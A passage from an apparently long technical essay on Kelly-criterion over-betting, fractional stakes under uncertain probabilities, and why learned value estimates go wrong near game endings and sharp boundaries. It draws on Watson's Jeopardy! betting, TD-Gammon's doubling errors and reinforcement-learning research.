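| 55% | 10% | 0.50% | 150 times the start |
| 57.5% | 15% | 0.37% | 42 times the start |
| 60% | 20% | −0.01% | 0.87 times the start |
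| 65% | 30% | −1.62% | less than a millionth of the start |

Overestimating a 55% chance of winning by five percentage points doubles the stake to 20% of wealth and eliminates long-run growth. Each bet is still favourable and raises expected wealth by 2%, but a win followed by a loss turns $100 into $120 and then into $96. The average depends on a small number of gamblers who win far more than 55% of their bets, while a typical gambler slowly loses money.

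Ziemba and MacLean write in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* that, as a general rule, growth falls to about zero at twice the Kelly stake, apart from any interest on the money held back. In their blackjack example, with a 2% edge for the player, staking more than the Kelly amount also reduces the chance of doubling the bankroll before losing half of it. They conclude that nobody should stake more than the Kelly amount. A gambler who stakes less gives up some growth for more safety.

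### Staking less when the probability is uncertain

According to Aldous and Bruss, if a gambler's true chance of winning an even-money bet is 0.5 + δ and their estimate is off by ξ in either direction, growth is approximately 2(δ² − ξ²) per bet, as long as the gambler still thinks the bet is worth making. An error as large as δ therefore removes all the growth, while an error of 0.4δ removes only 16% of it.

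Many gamblers stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, often half, because expected gains fall rapidly when a bettor has overestimated the edge (*Who has the best probabilities?*, 2025). The horse-racing bettor Bill Benter also used fractional Kelly stakes to make his betting less sensitive to errors in his estimates (*KellyBench*, 2026).

The best fraction follows from the same approximation. Suppose the errors average zero and have standard deviation σ. A gambler who stakes a fraction k of the estimated Kelly amount has an expected growth of about

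4kδ² − 2k²(δ² + σ²)

which is highest at k = δ² / (δ² + σ²). (This version ignores the gambler's option of passing when the estimated edge is negative.) The formula favours smaller stakes even though overestimates and underestimates are equally common. An error in either direction moves the stake away from its best size, and reducing all the stakes also reduces this variation.

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, found that reducing stakes in this way improved on the unadjusted Kelly criterion in simulations and on tennis betting data. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) reports that a method that allows for errors in the estimated probabilities staked much less than standard Kelly betting and earned the highest returns of the methods compared. Chu, Wu and Swartz, in *Modified Kelly Criteria*, also found smaller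 stakes in every case they studied, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on how they scored errors.

A commenter on *never go full kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong that recommends the fraction above, raised a serious objection to cutting stakes merely because a probability is uncertain. The commenter argued that a probability already includes the bettor's uncertainty. If events to which a bettor gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, then 60% is the right number to put into the Kelly formula, however unsure the bettor feels. The post's author replied that well-calibrated forecasts can still be poorly informed, and that someone who always says 50% should not bet against people who know more.

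Specifying which probability goes into the formula resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose a bettor's own estimate is 60%, a betting market's price implies 50%, and past results suggest giving the two equal weight. The combined estimate is 55%, and its full Kelly stake is 10% of the bankroll, half the stake for 60%. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) makes the same point that taking a fraction of the Kelly stake on a raw estimate is equivalent to taking the full stake on an estimate already corrected for its likely error. Doing both corrects for the same error twice, which in this example would cut the stake to 5% and, if the true chance is 55%, reduce growth by a quarter.

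The commenter's argument applies to a learned estimator only if the estimator's predictions are well calibrated within each region. If they are regularly too optimistic in endgames, full stakes there will be too large.

### The cost of staking less

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation in which the gambler knew the true probabilities, so there was no need to bet less to allow for estimation error. Each run started with $1,000 and consisted of 700 bets at various odds, all with an expected profit of 14%. The median final wealth over 1,000 runs was $17,269 with full Kelly stakes and $8,043 with half stakes. Final wealth exceeded $50,000 in 302 runs with full stakes and in 30 with half stakes.

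Halving the stakes reduced the losses. The number of runs in which the gambler failed to finish ahead fell from 130 to 46, and the worst result rose from $18 to $145. Half stakes are therefore reasonable for someone who wants to avoid large losses, but in this simulation they led to much less growth.

When the probabilities are uncertain, the best fraction of the Kelly stake to bet depends on the size of the error relative to the edge. In the model that Aldous and Bruss use, if the true chance is 55% and the typical error is five percentage points, full Kelly stakes give growth of 0.12% per bet and half stakes give 0.30%. If the typical error is only one point, full stakes give 0.48% and half stakes give 0.37%. The formula for k requires the true edge, which the gambler doesn't know. Aldous and Bruss asked whether gamblers could do better by allowing for their typical accuracy, and in preliminary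 work found it difficult to improve on plain Kelly betting.

A single fraction is an especially poor remedy for regional errors, because the formula assumes that errors average zero. If an estimator is always five points too high in one region, where the true chance is 55%, halving its stakes there gives exactly the right bet. In another region, where it estimates 52.5% for the same true chance, its stakes are already half what they should be, and halving them again reduces growth from 0.38% to 0.22% per bet. Scaling all bets down also leaves their relative sizes unchanged. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) describes a trader who, after moving to half-Kelly stakes, still bets too little on the profitable side of a match and more on the losing side.

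Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017) argue in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* that even the full Kelly stake can be too cautious. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the Kelly criterion rules out any stake that carries even a tiny chance of losing everything. If the assumed distribution of returns has no limit on its losses, the Kelly stake can be zero, however attractive the bet is otherwise. The same calculation on a sample from that distribution can give a much larger stake, because the sample may contain none of the extreme losses.

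At the other extreme, no positive fraction helps a gambler with no edge. Whelan simulated bettors whose beliefs were the true probabilities plus random errors, betting against bookmakers who knew the true probabilities and took a 4% margin. The best stake was zero, and bettors who followed the Kelly criterion lost 8% of their wealth over 52 bets, since most bets that looked favourable did so only because of the errors.

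### Large bets that are not over-bets

Whether a bet is an over-bet depends on the bettor's true objective, not just the bet's size. For example, rollouts recommended that the trailing *Jeopardy!* contestant with $10,400 bet everything at a 70% chance of a right answer. A Kelly bettor, who wants to grow a bankroll, would stake only 40%, or $4,160, at the same chance, but the contestant is trying to win one game.

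The slopes explain why the all-in bet is correct. Raising the bet from $1,000 to $10,400 adds 31 percentage points to the contestant's chance of winning after a right answer and subtracts 28 after a wrong one. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the gain is 21.7 points and the loss is 8.4. Tesauro and colleagues observe that the curve for wrong answers flattens as the bet grows, because a contestant who has already lost most of the money has little chance of winning anyway. They suggest that people may avoid the bet because a wrong answer makes defeat nearly certain, even though this is part of why the bet is correct.

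Changing the objective can turn a good bet into a mistake. Suppose a larger bet raises Watson's chance of finishing first by six percentage points and its chance of finishing third by eight, so its chance of finishing second falls by 14. In a practice game, where only first place counted, the bet gains six points. In the televised match, where second place earned half credit, it loses one point, because the lower chance of finishing second subtracts seven. Tesauro and colleagues describe the half credit as an additional form of risk control.

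A deliberate preference for risk is harder to classify. The economist Paul Samuelson, a long-standing critic of the Kelly criterion, imagined an investor called Tom who values wealth by its square root instead of its logarithm. At even money with a 55% chance of winning, Whelan's formula for such preferences gives Tom a stake of 19.8%. This is almost the same as the stake of the gambler who mistakenly believed the chance was 60%, and it produces almost no long-run growth. The gambler over-bet because he wanted growth, but Tom did not over-bet by the definition, because he has correct probabilities and is maximising his own objective.

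Ziemba still says that Tom is over-betting, because a smaller stake would give him more growth and more security. Samuelson would reply that maximising growth is not the same as maximising what Tom wants, and Ziemba accepts that this is mathematically correct. They disagree about which objective is sensible, so measuring Tom's bets more accurately would not settle the dispute. The same problem arises when an outsider judges a program's bets without knowing what its developers designed it to maximise.

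Poker players use the word "overbet" differently, for any bet larger than the pot, whether or not it is a mistake. A player who bluffs with $150 into a $100 pot, and always loses when called, breaks even if the opponent folds 60% of the time. If the opponent folds 70% of the time to this bet but only 40% of the time to a $50 bet, the larger bluff earns $25 on average and the smaller one $10.

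## Why values are hard to learn near the end and at sharp boundaries

A network that smooths over a step in the true values can cause large betting errors, and Watson's worst errors came near the end of the game. This is puzzling because the last few states before the end ought to be the easiest to learn. Few random events separate them from a known result, and TD learning corrects their estimates first.

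### How values turn into steps

The play still to come smooths the value function, so the function is less smooth near the end, when little play remains. Suppose a player wins if their score is above zero after a series of fair coin tosses, each of which adds or subtracts one point. The table compares a player who is one point ahead with one who is one point behind.

| Tosses left | Chance of winning, one point ahead | Chance of winning, one point behind | Difference in points |
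|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 8.0 |
| 20 | 58.8% | 41.2% | 17.6 |
| 4 | 68.8% | 31.3% | 37.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |

A two-point difference usually matters less than the remaining tosses when 100 are left, but it decides the game when none are left. A network that gives similar scores similar values can therefore learn the values easily with 100 tosses left, but has great difficulty with the abrupt change in value at the end. The $400 jumps in Watson's equity curve, with four clues left, are abrupt changes of the same kind.

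Values can also jump sharply in tasks where chance plays little part. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) examined cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. It found that the true values jump between neighbouring pole angles, even under very simple policies, and that a network trained on samples of those values learned roughly their average. *One for All* (2026) reports large jumps in the value function of MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. On these tasks, the error between successive estimates was near zero in the opening steps of an episode and later grew to about 10, compared with values of around 100.

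In the simplest example in *CACTO-BIC* (Alboni, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026), a robot on a line settles into one of two low-cost positions, and the true cost jumps at the point that separates the starting positions leading to each. The critic, a value estimator that guides the training of another model, learned a smooth curve through the jump, so it was too pessimistic on the good side and too optimistic on the bad side. Watson's underestimate of its lockout potential is the error to expect on the good side of a threshold.

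A critic can reverse a sharp jump in value, which is worse than smoothing it. *Zero Collapse* (2026) examines a bidding task with two decisions left, in which the true value of a bid jumps to about 15 just above a threshold and then falls as the bid rises. The critic's values dropped at the threshold instead, so the program it was training learned to prefer bids just too low to succeed. This result comes from one checkpoint of one training run, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

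### Networks learn the smooth parts first

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Any curve can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A gentle slope consists mostly of slow waves, while a step needs waves of every frequency. For a very wide network trained on squared error, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, give the error left in component i after t training updates as

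error_i(t) = e^(−ηλ_i t) · error_i(0)

Here η is the learning rate, and λ_i depends on the network's design and sets how fast the network learns that component. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. For these networks, λ falls roughly with the square of the frequency, according to *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (Li and Pathak, 2021). A wave of ten times the frequency therefore needs about 100 times as many updates. When training has removed 99% of the error in the lower-frequency wave, it has removed less than 5% of the error in the higher-frequency one.

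The formula is an idealisation, and Li and Pathak note that real networks sometimes depart from it. Still, researchers have observed the same order of learning in many kinds of network. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) adds that errors in the fast waves can persist after the training loss has almost stopped falling, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that the network has learned the steps. The bias is weaker in ReLU networks because each unit can put a kink in the learned function.

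Yang and colleagues tested whether spectral bias was responsible for poor value estimates. In their artificial task, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward equals the state. There are two actions, and each determines the next state from the current one using a randomly drawn line with ten kinks. These rules are simple, but the true value function is very jagged. A network with four layers of 400 units, trained by bootstrapping for 400 passes through the data, produced a curve that was much too smooth.

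The same network still underfitted when trained directly on the true values, so bootstrapping alone could not explain the underfitting. A network with 12 layers did no better, but the original four-layer network fitted well when trained for 2,000 passes instead of 400. It was large enough but had needed more updates.

In their task, the value function became more jagged as the number of remaining steps grew, and also as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.99. This is the opposite of the pattern in the coin game. Actions in this task have fixed outcomes, so each additional step adds kinks that no randomness averages out. Values are therefore hardest to learn near the end only if earlier play involves enough chance to blur the thresholds, as it does in *Jeopardy!*.

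### Fourier features and their cost

To fix this, Yang and colleagues changed the network's first layer. Each unit in the new layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs its sine, called a Fourier feature. The weights start at random values, and a setting called the bandwidth controls their typical size. Larger weights produce faster waves. Because the later layers receive fast waves as inputs, they can learn to produce a step much sooner. With this layer, the network fitted the artificial task in 400 passes. In a simulation of a running four-legged robot, it matched the ordinary network with a sixth as many updates, which cut the training time by 32%.

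The choice of bandwidth involves a trade-off. Li and Pathak worked out how far an update at one state changes the estimate at another in a simplified two-layer network whose inputs lie on a sphere of radius one. For states a distance d apart, the effect relative to the updated state itself is

(1 − d²/4) · e^(−σ²d²/2)

where σ is the spread of the random weights. With σ = 1, a state half a unit away moves 83% as much as the updated one. With σ = 10, it hardly moves at all. A large σ therefore lets the network represent a step, but states with little data then get almost no help from their neighbours, and the network fits noise in its targets as readily as real detail.

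Yang and colleagues believed that ordinary value networks mainly underfit the real signal, while Li and Pathak were more concerned about noise in bootstrapped targets and mostly used a small σ to filter it out. Both teams reported better performance, so the right setting probably depends on the task. Yang and colleagues also found they needed at least 40 Fourier features for every input.

Later experiments found similar drawbacks. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) fed a network polynomials of its inputs, where a higher degree allows finer detail. Degree 8 worked best on Acrobot, a task with a two-jointed pendulum, but its performance collapsed on cart-pole, where degree 4 did well. The paper's explanation is that cart-pole has a simple value function, so the extra detail only fitted noise. This is hard to reconcile with the jumps that *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* found in the same task. *Frequency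 and Generalisation of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that Fourier features lost their advantage over ReLU units, and sometimes did worse, when the researchers added moderate noise to the inputs after training.

### How errors spread from a boundary

Bootstrapping can carry an error at a boundary far into the states beyond it. Penedones and colleagues call this leakage propagation. Besides the two-room map, they tested an S-shaped corridor with two reward zones, where the middle stretch was worth almost nothing. The network received only the agent's coordinates, so two points on either side of a thin wall looked nearly identical, even though the walk between them was long. Monte Carlo regression made errors close to the walls, while TD learning overestimated the whole middle stretch because value leaked in through both walls.

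Leakage occurs when states look alike but have different futures, such as two *Jeopardy!* scores just above and just below a lockout. An abrupt change in value from one moment to the next doesn't necessarily cause it. For example, value drops as soon as an agent collects a large reward, but if the states before and after look different, the network can learn separate values for them.

Penedones and colleagues proved that leakage must occur in a simple chain of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. From any state above 0, the agent moves one state up with probability p, which is below one half, and otherwise one state down. There are no rewards, so every true value is zero. The only flaw is that the network is stuck with an error of α at state 0, which stands for a wall with valuable states behind it. TD learning settles when every other estimate equals the discounted average of its neighbours:

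v(s) = γ · [p · v(s + 1) + (1 − p) · v(s − 1)]

The solution is v(s) = α · r^s, so the error shrinks by the same factor r with each state. Substituting this into the equation gives a quadratic with two roots. The larger root would make the estimates grow without limit, which leaves

r = [1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)γ²)] / (2pγ)

When p = 0.4 and the discount factor is 0.99, r is about 0.956, and 64% of the error remains ten states from the wall. With a discount factor of 0.9, r falls to about 0.734, and only 5% remains. Monte Carlo regression would give every state above 0 its correct value of zero, because every game that starts in one of those states returns zero.

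As with the false solutions to the gambler's problem, TD learning can't detect the mistake. If α is 0.10 and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimates for states 1 and 2 are 0.0956 and 0.0913. The discounted average of state 1's neighbours is 0.99 × (0.4 × 0.0913 + 0.6 × 0.10) = 0.0956, which equals the estimate for state 1.

As the discount factor approaches 1, r also approaches 1 and the error stops fading. This matters for games because a program that estimates the chance of winning normally uses no discount. Games end with known results, which limit the error. But if the chain ends at state 10 with a known result of zero, 88% of the error still remains at state 5 and 34% at state 9, one step from the end.

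A result by the mathematician Yann Ollivier helps explain this behaviour. In random walks where each move is as common as its reverse, TD learning minimises a sum of two terms. One is the usual squared error, with weight 1 − γ. The other, with weight γ, measures how much the error differs between one state and the next. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the second term gets 99% of the weight, so TD learning favours a wide, flat error over a narrow one.

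Monte Carlo regression isn't always better than temporal-difference (TD) learning. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) compared the two using a model with a built-in error. TD learning did worse with plenty of data but better when data was scarce, because its estimates varied less by chance. The paper proposes using TD learning and correcting its estimate wherever it falls outside a confidence interval based on final results.

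Penedones and colleagues also repaired the leak directly by transforming the coordinates by hand so that points on opposite sides of a wall were far apart. TD learning then produced sharp boundaries and much smaller errors. Transformations that a network learned from the agent's movements also helped, but less. The lockout input that IBM's researchers gave Watson's Game 2 network is a similar repair to the hand-made transformation.

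### States that training rarely visits

Every game ends, but most end in one of a few common ways. A network could train on millions of *Jeopardy!* games but very few in which a distant second-place player finds the last Daily Double with two clues left.

Training also gives such states little weight, because the usual loss counts each state's squared error in proportion to how often the state comes up in play. An error of 0.2 in states that make up 1% of visits adds only as much to the loss as an error of 0.02 across all states. Training may leave the rare states wrong if correcting them would make the values of common states even slightly worse.

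One remedy is to start more training episodes from the difficult states. Alboni and colleagues trained a second network to predict the size of the critic's errors, then started new episodes where the predicted errors were largest. In each episode, a numerical planner works out a good path from the starting state. They reached comparable results with 30–40% as many episodes, although training the second network took extra time.

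### Mishandled endings and time limits

Some errors near the end come from how developers set up training. Most simulations stop after a fixed number of steps, and *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes two common mistakes in handling this limit.

The first occurs when the time limit is part of the task but the network's input doesn't include the time left. The same position can then be worth a lot early on and nothing at the last moment, and the network learns an average. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid has three moves to reach a goal worth 50 or another worth 20, and each move subtracts 1. Without the time left as an input, the agent learns a value of 49 for the cells next to the larger goal, which is correct if it has a move left. By the paper's formula, a cell four moves away gets a value of about 12. The agent can't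 reach the goal from there in three moves, so the true value is zero and it should stay where it is. Instead, it heads for the goal and loses 1 on each move without reaching it.

The second mistake is to treat a time limit as a real ending when it exists only to make training convenient. Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.99, so every state is worth 100. If the simulation stops and the program counts no later rewards, the training target for the last state is 1, which is too low. If the reward were −1 per step, the target would be −1 when the true value is −100, which is too high.

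The remedy is to bootstrap at such a cutoff, just as in the middle of an episode. With this change, Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements, particularly on two tasks in which the robot often reaches the time limit. According to the paper, researchers often overlook how these cutoffs are handled or fail to document it.

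### Telling the causes apart

These causes can produce similar-looking errors, but they respond to different changes in training.

| Suspected cause | Change to try | Expected result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bias | Train the same network for longer on accurate values | The step becomes sharper without new data or a larger network |
| Leakage propagation | Train on final results instead of bootstrapped targets | The error shrinks to a narrow strip at the boundary |
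| Rarely visited states | Add training games that start in the affected states | The error falls there with the same network and method |
| Missing time limit | Add the time left to the input | One position gets different values at different times |
| Cutoffs treated as endings | Bootstrap at cutoffs | The values near the time limit recover |

Checking the time limits first makes sense because it requires only reading the code and the list of inputs. The other causes often occur together. Leakage spreads an existing error, which can come from spectral bias or a lack of data. Training on final results would then correct most of the affected region but leave the original error at the boundary, which a longer run or more examples might correct. Training on final results also can't replace a missing input. An agent whose inputs omit the time left will still learn an average over early and late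 visits.

A missing time limit is unlikely to explain Watson's errors, since its inputs included the number of clues left. Watson improved after the researchers added the lockout input, but this fits the other explanations about equally well, because such an input turns a complicated boundary into a simple one that is faster to learn, easier to learn from few examples, and less likely to leak. The researchers did not report a longer training run, a version trained only on final results, or one trained with extra endgames, any of which would have narrowed down the cause.

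### Training values by classification

Since 2024, much of the work on better value estimates has changed the loss that the network minimises. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) divides the range of possible values into bins and has the network output a probability for each bin, as in classification, instead of a single number. The estimated value is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities.

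The simplest accurate target splits its probability between two bins. If the bin centres are 0.1 apart, a target of 0.53 becomes 70% on 0.5 and 30% on 0.6. The best-performing version, HL-Gauss, spreads the target over about six neighbouring bins in a bell curve. This blurs the value at one state without mixing in the values of nearby states, so it doesn't directly flatten a step. Training then minimises cross-entropy, a loss that penalises the network for giving low probability to the target's bins.

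HL-Gauss improved results by about 30% on Atari games with one type of large network and by 67% on simulated robot manipulation. A network with the same bins but a squared-error loss did no better than an ordinary one, so most of the gain came from the loss. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to HL-Gauss coping better with targets that are noisy or change during training. When they added random noise to the rewards, HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error. Their evidence from random changes to the agent's actions is less clear. According to the text, HL-Gauss did better only when the game included this randomness, but a figure caption states the opposite.

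Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that a small average absolute error gives a stronger guarantee of good decisions than a small average squared error, and that cross-entropy losses are more closely aligned with absolute error. Their experiments used linear models, so they are weaker evidence about large networks.

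More recent work has extended the method and found some limits. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* used cross-entropy to train large value networks on more than 280 tasks. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), an HL-Gauss critic with 51 bins outperformed the standard version over five training runs, but the paper's own method did better still. HL-Gauss also requires developers to choose the range of values in advance. The method in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) learns the range instead. It matched HL-Gauss on most tasks and beat it on some.

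These gains are not direct evidence that classification fits steps better. The closest evidence on regional errors comes from *Start Classifying* (2026), which trained critics to estimate the chance that a language model's partly written answer to a mathematics problem would be correct. The paper estimated the true chance by having the model finish each answer 256 times. HL-Gauss reduced the Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, by 19.4% overall. The score improved most on answers with a less than 50% chance of success, falling from 0.296 to 0.121.

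Two controls suggest that dividing values into classes is not enough alone to improve on squared error. Across five sets of problems, language models trained with a squared-error critic solved 15.9% on average, compared with 18.7% for HL-Gauss. A critic with only two classes, right and wrong, gave 15.5%, and one that put each target entirely in a single bin gave 14.9%. All the models came from one family and had between four and seven billion parameters.

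## Why low average error does not protect decisions

The Brier score, like most measures of an estimator's accuracy, is an average over many states, so it can be low even when errors in one region are large. Suppose a network's estimates of the chance of winning are off by 0.5 percentage points in 98% of states and by 10 points in the other 2%. The average error is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.69 points, which looks excellent.

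### Averages count states, not decisions

Training and testing usually weight each state by how often it comes up in play, but the harm an error does depends on how often it affects a choice. Most states in a *Jeopardy!* game, for example, involve no bet. Suppose the average error is 10 points in 2% of states and 0.5 points in the rest, which gives an overall average of 0.69 points. If 30% of the choices that decide games fall in the inaccurate 2%, the average error across all the deciding choices is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.35 points, nearly five times the overall average.

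The average error can also improve while the region gets worse. If further training reduces the error outside the region from 0.5 to 0.3 points but raises the error inside it from 10 to 15, the average falls from 0.69 to 0.59. The average squared error would rise, because it counts large errors more heavily. Before the further training, the region contributes 29% of the average error and 89% of the average squared error. But neither average measures whether an error changes a choice.

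### A bound based on the largest error

A guarantee about decisions can start from the largest error in any state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved one by slightly tightening an earlier result. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value under the best possible policy. If a program always makes the greedy choice, the value it loses compared with the best policy is, in every state,

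loss ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

The proof first bounds the loss from a single choice. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the states that can follow it. Each state's estimated value is within ε of its true value, so the average is too, and the estimated value of an action is off by at most γε. In the worst case, the estimate for the greedy choice is γε too high and the estimate for the best action is γε too low. The greedy choice is therefore at most 2γε worse than the best action.

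The program then keeps making greedy choices, which may also be mistakes. Let L be the largest loss from any state. From the next state onwards the program can lose at most L, which discounting reduces to γL. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

The bus engine example from Rawat, with γ = 0.9, shows that the loss can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose an estimator puts the value of low mileage 0.1284 too low and the value of high mileage 0.1284 too high, errors of 2% to 3%. These errors are just large enough that the greedy choice is to keep a high-mileage engine forever. The bound is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1284 / 0.1 = 2.31, and the engine's value falls by 2.31, from 4.31 to 2. The loss reaches the bound because the program repeats the worst possible mistake in every period.

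For a single choice with nothing to decide afterwards, the loss is at most 2ε, where ε is the largest error in the estimated action values. A network that is off by 0.69 points in every state can therefore lose at most 1.4 points on a single bet. The network with the inaccurate region has the same average error but could lose up to 20. A program that makes at most k choices in a game can lose at most 2kε. These bounds are more useful for games than the general formula, which becomes infinite when there is no discounting, as is usual in games.

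### What the bound leaves out

Calculating ε requires the true values, which the network is supposed to estimate. Singh and Yee describe a bound that can be calculated without them. Let δ be the largest gap between an estimate and the value the Bellman equation gives using the estimates for the next states. Then ε is at most δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a gap of only 0.001, ε could be as large as 0.1 and the loss as large as 19.8, so the bound is useless if values run from 0 to 1. Without discounting, δ places no limit on ε, so false solutions to the gambler's problem can satisfy the equation exactly and still be badly wrong.

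Baxter and Bartlett (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, raised two further objections to relying on the bound. The first is that most training methods minimise average squared error rather than the largest error. The second is that in many practical problems, even a method that minimised the largest error would leave it too large for the bound to be useful.

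A program can also fail badly while losing little value. Singh and Yee point out that with heavy discounting, a program that never reaches its goal may score almost as well as one that does. For example, if a reward of 1 is ten steps away and γ is 0.5, heading for it is worth about 0.001, so a program that never gets there loses only that much.

Researchers use the bound despite these limits. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same formula for programs that adjust uncertain outcomes for risk.

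### Choices depend on differences between values

Large errors can also be harmless. Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, give an example with two states whose true values are 10 and 5. Estimates of 15 and 0 rank the states correctly despite a squared error of 25, while estimates of 7 and 8 rank them incorrectly with a squared error of 9.

Weaver and Baxter also constructed a small problem in which training makes the choices worse. Its two states, A and B, have true values of 0.64 and 1.44, but the estimator has only one weight, w, and returns 2w for A and w for B. They started it at estimates of −20 for A and −10 for B, which are far too low but in the right order. TD learning then moved the estimates to 1.76 and 0.88. These are the most accurate values this estimator can produce, given how often each state occurs, but they make the program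 prefer A, the worse state.

An experiment tested whether this happens in a real game by training backgammon programs modelled on TD-Gammon, but with a simpler network that had no hidden layer. In about half of the runs, the program improved, got noticeably worse for a while, and then recovered. To allow accuracy to be measured during such a decline, one network was frozen after 6,500 training games and kept playing while a copy learned from its games. Playing out each of 2,000 positions 200 times provided the reference.

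The copy's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 46% to 30%. Its estimation error rose at first, which would explain part of the decline. The error then halved, but the win rate kept falling.

This is direct evidence that more accurate values can lead to worse play, although the detailed measurements come from one run of a very simple network. The effect was also temporary, since the programs in the original experiment eventually won about 80% of their games, whether or not their play had declined along the way. Weaver and Baxter proposed training on the difference in value between the two states a choice could lead to, instead of on each state's value. They tested this on the two-state problem and a jointed-pendulum task, both with only two options at each step.

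A network can rank every score correctly and still recommend the wrong bet, because the best bet depends on the curvature of the values.

### Why TD-Gammon moved well but made doubling errors

TD-Gammon's errors on similar positions cancelled out when it chose a move, but not when it made decisions about doubling the stakes.

In backgammon, a player may offer to double the stakes before rolling the dice. The opponent must either accept or give up the game and lose the current stake. Tesauro left this decision out of the network's training and instead fed its estimates into a theoretical formula from the 1970s. The loss from declining is known exactly, so it contains no error that could offset an error in the estimated value of playing on.

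For example, suppose a player has a 30% chance of winning and a 15% chance of losing a gammon, which counts double. Declining the double loses one point. Leaving aside later doubles and the player's own chance of a gammon, accepting has an expected result of 2 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.55 − 4 × 0.15 = −1.10 points, so the player should decline. If a network estimates the chance of losing a gammon at 5%, the calculation gives −0.90 and the program accepts. This is an error of a tenth of a point at the original stakes, and errors of that size were common in TD-Gammon's estimates.

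According to Jay Scott's web page *the neural net backgammon programs*, the backgammon expert Kit Woolsey confirmed that TD-Gammon made this mistake, accepting too many doubles in certain types of position because it underestimated its chance of losing a gammon. The errors were small overall. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, judged that the last version Tesauro described played within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans. The only real problems he saw were minor errors in endgames and doubling. Some of the doubling errors may have come from the formula instead of the network.

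Experts noticed the same difference when they used weaker programs for rollouts. Tesauro reports that they trusted the results for comparing moves in most normal positions, but less for doubling decisions.

### The highest estimate tends to be too high

When errors differ between actions, an action is more likely to have the highest estimate, and so to be the greedy choice, if its error is positive. The chosen action therefore tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are correct on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and reinforcement learning researchers call it maximisation bias.

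Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the effect. Suppose n actions have the same true value and each estimate has an independent error, equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε. The largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). Stretching this to the range from −ε to ε gives an expected excess of

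ε · (n − 1) / (n + 1)

This excess is a third of ε for two actions, two-thirds for five and 98% for 100. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the excess is at most σ√(2 ln n) for n actions, according to *QSIM* (2026), which studies teams of programs that act together. Five programs with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, so the limit is about 4.8σ.

The bias disappears when the best action's true value is more than 2ε above the rest, because the errors can't change which action has the highest estimate, and the best action's own error averages zero. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little bias in games, which often have only a few good moves, and more in navigation, where many movements are about equally good.

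If all the actions really are equal, picking an overrated one costs nothing. The harm comes when training uses the inflated estimate as a target. In Q-learning, a common form of TD learning, the network estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in state s. Its target is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Any excess in the maximum passes to the state before, where another maximum can add to it. If each maximum adds 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the excess can build up to 0.99.

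Thrun and Schwartz found such growth in a simulated robot task. Although no true value could exceed 1, one type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more. They also calculated that in an unfavourable case with five actions and a 60-step path to a reward of 1, Q-learning should fail if ε is above 0.0094.

More recent theory suggests that overestimates may also take longer to correct. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate limits on the size of positive and negative errors as learning proceeds, for values stored in a table. The limit for positive errors can shrink more slowly because the maximum over actions can select and amplify them. These are worst-case limits, so positive errors don't always last longer in practice, but Lee constructed examples in which they do.

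### Using a second estimator

Double Q-learning trains two estimators on different experience. One picks the action, and the other supplies its value for the training target. If their errors are independent, the second estimator is no more likely to overestimate an action that the first overestimates than any other action.

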